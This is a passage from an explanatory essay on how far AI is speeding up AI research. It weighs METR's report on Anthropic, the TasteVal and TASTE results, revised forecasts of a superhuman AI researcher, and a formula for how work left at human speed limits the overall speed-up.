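| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The index combines many benchmarks into one score. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

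METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the METR team was not unanimous about the doubling and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

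*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration and found no obvious ones for the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely METR examined any of them, including the loss of context between sessions.

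METR reports that Anthropic redacted much more than that, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The 80% figure remains one team's guess, which outsiders cannot test.

AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The doubling therefore happened with people who could remember last month's decisions and notice when an agent contradicted them. This is good evidence that agents can greatly speed up research despite session limits, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same without those people.

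### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only the software side speeds up, it has to run about two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour $L$ and on the computing power $C$ available for experiments. If both matter equally,

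$$\text{software progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, labour must grow by the square of the acceleration, a factor of four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher now works as if they were ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, reporting an average 12-fold speed-up from the best internal model. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra also stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten, so the agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems.

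Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that $C$ stayed the same. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. METR's statement about training compute doesn't resolve the objection, because training a model and running experiments are separate uses of compute.

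### TasteVal's test of experimental judgement

Researchers are valuable partly because they choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill in AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent. A run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or after 120 hours of real time.

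The score measures efficiency, so a model that reaches the best human expert's result with half the computing power gets a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best attempt on each problem among 24 experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

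The models' final scores, however, show no such change in trend, possibly because progress on a problem flattens out. Suppose an expert scores 0.70 after 20 hours of computing and 0.72 after 40. A model that reaches 0.72 in 20 hours is twice as efficient, but it scores only 0.02 higher than the expert did in the same time. The faster trend matters for forecasts if computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show that models now find much better answers than before.

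### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project mostly found progress slower than in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%.

Their forecasts had begun to shorten before METR's report. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered that requirement a serious weakness of the method. They didn't know which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, so they added methods based on engineers' speed-up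 and on revenue.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

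METR's report was their main reason. They calculated that it implied a pace 1.7 times the historical one because of AI. METR's own figures give about the same result, since 80% of a 0.9-fold increase is

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

Even in the most aggressive version of their August forecast, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of predicting when the AI researcher would arrive.

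| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
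| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods give similar results partly because they share evidence, much of it from one company. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's argument, the 1.7 figure falls to 1.45. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

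None of the simple extrapolations adds time for problems with large codebases or memory. This is partly an advantage, because the measured pace already includes whatever time researchers lose to incoherent agents. But that pace was measured while people could repair the agents' mistakes, so it is weak evidence of when companies will no longer need those people.

### Incoherence as a delay to full automation

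The case for a delay is strongest where agents have to work alone, because a contradiction that no person notices stays in the project and later sessions build on it. This fits well with METR's finding that AI still made no major autonomous contribution to the most important parts of training. It also fits Cuadron and Gupta's results, in which even the best model left mistakes in nearly half of its chains of requests and models could not reliably spot their own errors.

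But these findings don't show that separate sessions are why Anthropic's agents lack autonomy. The agents may choose poor directions, or a failed training run may be too expensive to risk. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the failure rate did not rise as the history grew.

The likely delay is also short by the standards of these forecasts. If progress on the gaps now runs at twice the 2024 pace, Lifland's estimate of three months for codebases falls to six weeks, FutureSearch's 11 months to five and a half, and the generous estimate of 31 months to about 16. A 16-month delay would still overturn a forecast of 2027, so this position depends on whether one believes FutureSearch's estimate for vague goals, which accounts for more than half of the 31 months.

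### Research as short, checkable experiments

Perhaps AI research is better compared to a series of short experiments than to a long engineering project. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. An agent can write such an experiment, run it and report the result in one session. TasteVal's results suggest that models can also choose the next experiment well, at least within one problem. If most research consists of such experiments, agents need to carry little more than a list of results from one session to the next.

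The list still has to mean the same thing over time. Suppose that in session 3 an agent removes duplicate questions from a test set and keeps the old file name. In session 20 another agent compares a new model's score on the cleaned set with an old model's score on the original and reports an improvement. The comparison is invalid, but no test fails because both experiments ran correctly. Requiring every result to include the test set's version number would prevent this, just as a shared list of codes would protect the mail program.

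Someone also has to choose the problem, which TasteVal fixes in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement for human researchers was 77%. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that skill at running experiments extends to choosing a research programme.

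Short experiments probably explain how Anthropic could speed up despite session limits. They are a weaker reason to expect a whole unsupervised research programme, with shared data and changing goals, to stay coherent.

### Better models and better memory

The trend supports the view that the problem is temporary. Anthropic has already removed context resets that an earlier model needed, and time horizons have grown from about one hour to 27 hours in 20 months. The share of Cuadron and Gupta's chains that contained a regression, which may be the most relevant measure, fell by nearly half between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5.

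Better memory has a weaker record, as most of the experiments that added notes found small gains. Even a much better model can't recover a decision that left no trace, like the one in Muku's login experiment. Strict scores on SlopCodeBench have barely changed, although that benchmark penalises many mistakes unrelated to memory.

This position fits the evidence on software best of the three. Each generation of agents makes fewer damaging mistakes, and engineers can turn many of the remaining conventions into automatic checks. There is no comparable evidence yet for research without a clear test. A forecast should therefore add some months for incoherence, mostly for work that nobody can check quickly, but shouldn't treat large codebases as a separate obstacle that adds several years.

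### The cost of work that stays at human speed

A simple formula shows how much a small remaining human role matters. Let $f$ be the share of the original working time that stays at human speed, and $s$ the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole then runs faster by

$$\frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

If 20 days of a 100-day project stay at human speed and AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. If only five days stay at human speed, it takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 days, or 6.9 times as fast.

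| Share at human speed | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 30 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 12.2 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 23.3 | 100 |

Incoherence can slow the 14.5-day project by adding work for agents or for people. If agents have to redo a fifth of their work because of lost decisions, they need 11.4 days instead of 9.5, and the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 6.1. If a person instead has to spend five extra days finding and repairing contradictions, the speed-up falls to 5.1. Faster agents would make the time lost to rework negligible, but they wouldn't reduce the person's five extra days, which lower the highest possible speed-up from 20 to 10.

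How much work agents repeat matters much less for forecasts than how much they leave for people to repair. Agents that forget constantly but have good tests might hardly slow research down.

By the same formula, Cotra's tenfold speed-up for researchers is possible only if less than 10% of their work stays at human speed, and the staff's 12-fold figure only if less than about 8% does. Those shares are low for a job that includes meetings, deciding what to study and waiting for training runs. If the speed-up figures are right, AI must be speeding up much of this other work as well as coding.

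Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the resulting speed-up for researchers is more than twofold in every economic model Kwa (2026) tried. Kwa describes this as his personal view and says others at METR disagree.

If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each result needed fixed amounts of both kinds of work, faster coding could at most double code output, as a reader of Kwa's analysis observed. An eightfold rise means that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. AI may be speeding up the other work, or people may be writing much more code for each useful result. Another reader described something like the second possibility, in which agents make product ideas easier to test but good ideas turn up about as often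 as before.

The formula leaves out some important features of real research. It assumes tasks happen one after another, but agents can run experiments while a person reviews earlier ones, which would make the research as a whole faster than the formula predicts. A three-week training run counts towards $f$ even though no person is working on it. People may also drop slow tasks that no longer seem worth doing.

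### Observations that would change the estimate

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track. The first three rows below use these measures, and the last uses METR's finding about autonomous contributions.

| Observation | Would suggest a lower $f$ | Would suggest a higher $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Fewer hours reviewing and correcting agents per result | Review hours grow along with agents' output |
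| Later audits of agents' work | Few serious mistakes, even with light review | Mistakes that slipped through, leading companies to add reviewers |
| Number of researchers | Progress continues at the same pace with fewer people | Faster progress keeps requiring more people |
| Autonomous work on training | Agents complete important parts alone | Agents still need rescuing after weeks of work |

Some evidence suggests that $f$ is higher outside the AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October report on a study in which human review took up the time saved by faster coding, so teams wrote more code without shipping more software. AI companies may have better tools and be more willing to merge code that nobody has read, but merging unread code lowers $f$ only as long as that code works.

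Time records would be most useful if they separated human work by reason. Session limits cause the hours spent restoring lost context, but not those spent choosing a direction or waiting for a training run. If four of the five remaining days in the earlier example were spent choosing directions, perfect memory would save only one. If the agents did that day's work at their usual speed, the project would run 7.4 times as fast instead of 6.9.
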